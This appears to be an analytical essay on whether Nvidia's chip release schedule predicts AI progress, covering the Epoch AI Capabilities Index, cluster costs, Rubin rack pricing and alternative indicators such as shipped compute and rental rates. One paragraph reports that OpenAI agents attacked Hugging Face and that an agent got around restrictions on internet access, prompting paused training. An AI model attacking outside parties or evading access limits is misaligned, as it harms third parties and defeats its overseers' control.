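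The longest recent gap between Nvidia's data-centre architectures was from June 2017, when it released the V100, to May 2020, when it released the A100. Language models improved greatly during that gap. OpenAI published its first GPT model, with 117 million parameters, in 2018 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. It trained GPT-3 on V100s. This shows that AI can improve very fast while its main chip supplier releases no new architecture. It doesn't prove that release schedules are irrelevant, because spending was growing quickly from a low base and Google brought out a new TPU during the gap.

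The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, and a later update gave 14 points a year since September 2024.

The 2024 acceleration is the only step in the index that might be due to a new chip generation. It came roughly a year after Hopper chips began shipping in volume, which is about the lag expected if they caused it. But OpenAI also released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the new training methods behind such models explain the acceleration at least as well. Blackwell chips began shipping in volume in late 2024, and the index has shown no clear step since. Astra, the best candidate for a Blackwell effect, is close to the existing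 trend.

A late chip generation probably wouldn't be visible in the index. In the fleet example, capability falls 2 to 3.4 months behind, or 2.5 to 4 points if the index rises 15 points a year. Releasing a single leading model a few months early or late changes the best score by as much. New chips also join a fleet gradually, so their effect would be spread over many models and several years.

Other events can slow the index even when hardware doesn't change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the index rises more slowly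 in late 2026, these decisions are a much more likely cause than Kyber, which wasn't due until 2027.

### If spending stops growing after 2027

Some forecasters expect training compute to grow about three times more slowly from 2027 to 2029 because of cost. The clusters of about 100,000 H100s that developers used in 2024 cost perhaps $4 billion to $5 billion each. A site with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, planned for 2026, might cost $22 billion to $35 billion. If costs kept rising about sixfold every two years, the largest cluster would cost around $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, which no company could easily afford.

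On these estimates, computing capacity has grown about 14-fold every two years, and better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of only 2.2. If budgets stopped growing, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years instead of less than two.

In that situation, the release schedule would matter much more, because developers with a fixed budget couldn't make up for a delay by buying more chips. If the same 2.2-fold gain per generation came every three years instead of every two, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years. The signal claim could therefore be a poor guide to 2026 but become more useful by 2030.

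Budgets show little sign yet of levelling off in 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75 per cent in its next financial year, which ends in January 2028, and it has committed to spending $203 billion with suppliers in that year. Those are a seller's plans, and customers could still cancel or delay orders. But the growth in effective compute from longer training runs may end sooner, around 2027.

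### Better indicators than the release schedule

The total computing capacity that chipmakers ship is a more direct measure. It is the number of each chip shipped times that chip's dense throughput in one number format, added up across all makers, including Google and Huawei. It rises when companies buy more old chips and falls when a new chip exists but few customers can get it.

Rubin's launch shows how far the mix of chips sold can lag behind the release schedule. In the quarter to October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. More than four-fifths came from other products, including $2.4 billion of Hopper products shipped to China. Before the quarter ended, Tom's Hardware estimated that $20 billion would correspond to between 183,500 and 286,100 Rubin chips if Nvidia sold only complete racks. The range is wide because the price of a rack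 is uncertain, with Tom's Hardware putting it at $5 million to $7.8 million. Shipment data by model would be far more useful than another announcement date, but Nvidia doesn't publish exact volumes.

Cost per operation at fixed precision measures whether a given budget buys more arithmetic. The comparison has to use one number format throughout, as Rubin's prices illustrate. Suppose a Blackwell rack costs $3 million. Blackwell and Rubin racks both hold 72 chip packages, so the change in cost per operation is the ratio of their prices divided by the ratio of their speeds.

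| Price of a Rubin rack | Cost of BF16 arithmetic, compared with Blackwell | Cost of FP8 arithmetic, compared with Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 4% higher | 52% lower |
| $7.8 million | 63% higher | 26% lower |

On these assumptions, the new generation gives developers less arithmetic per dollar if they train in BF16, but considerably more if they train in FP8. The calculation leaves out electricity, which would usually favour the newer chip. It also covers only arithmetic, and the cost of memory bandwidth is a better comparison for a company that serves chatbots.

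Rental rates for chips already in use are easier to find, and they change more quickly. When they rise, demand for computing is growing faster than supply. A fall means either that supply has caught up or that customers are losing interest, and analysts need shipment figures to tell which.

Prices could slow progress in 2027 even if every product arrives on time. Nvidia absorbed some of its higher component costs in 2026 to honour existing orders, and it plans to change its prices in the next financial year to recover them. If prices rise as fast as chips improve, yearly releases will give developers with fixed budgets no more computing capacity than the old chips would.
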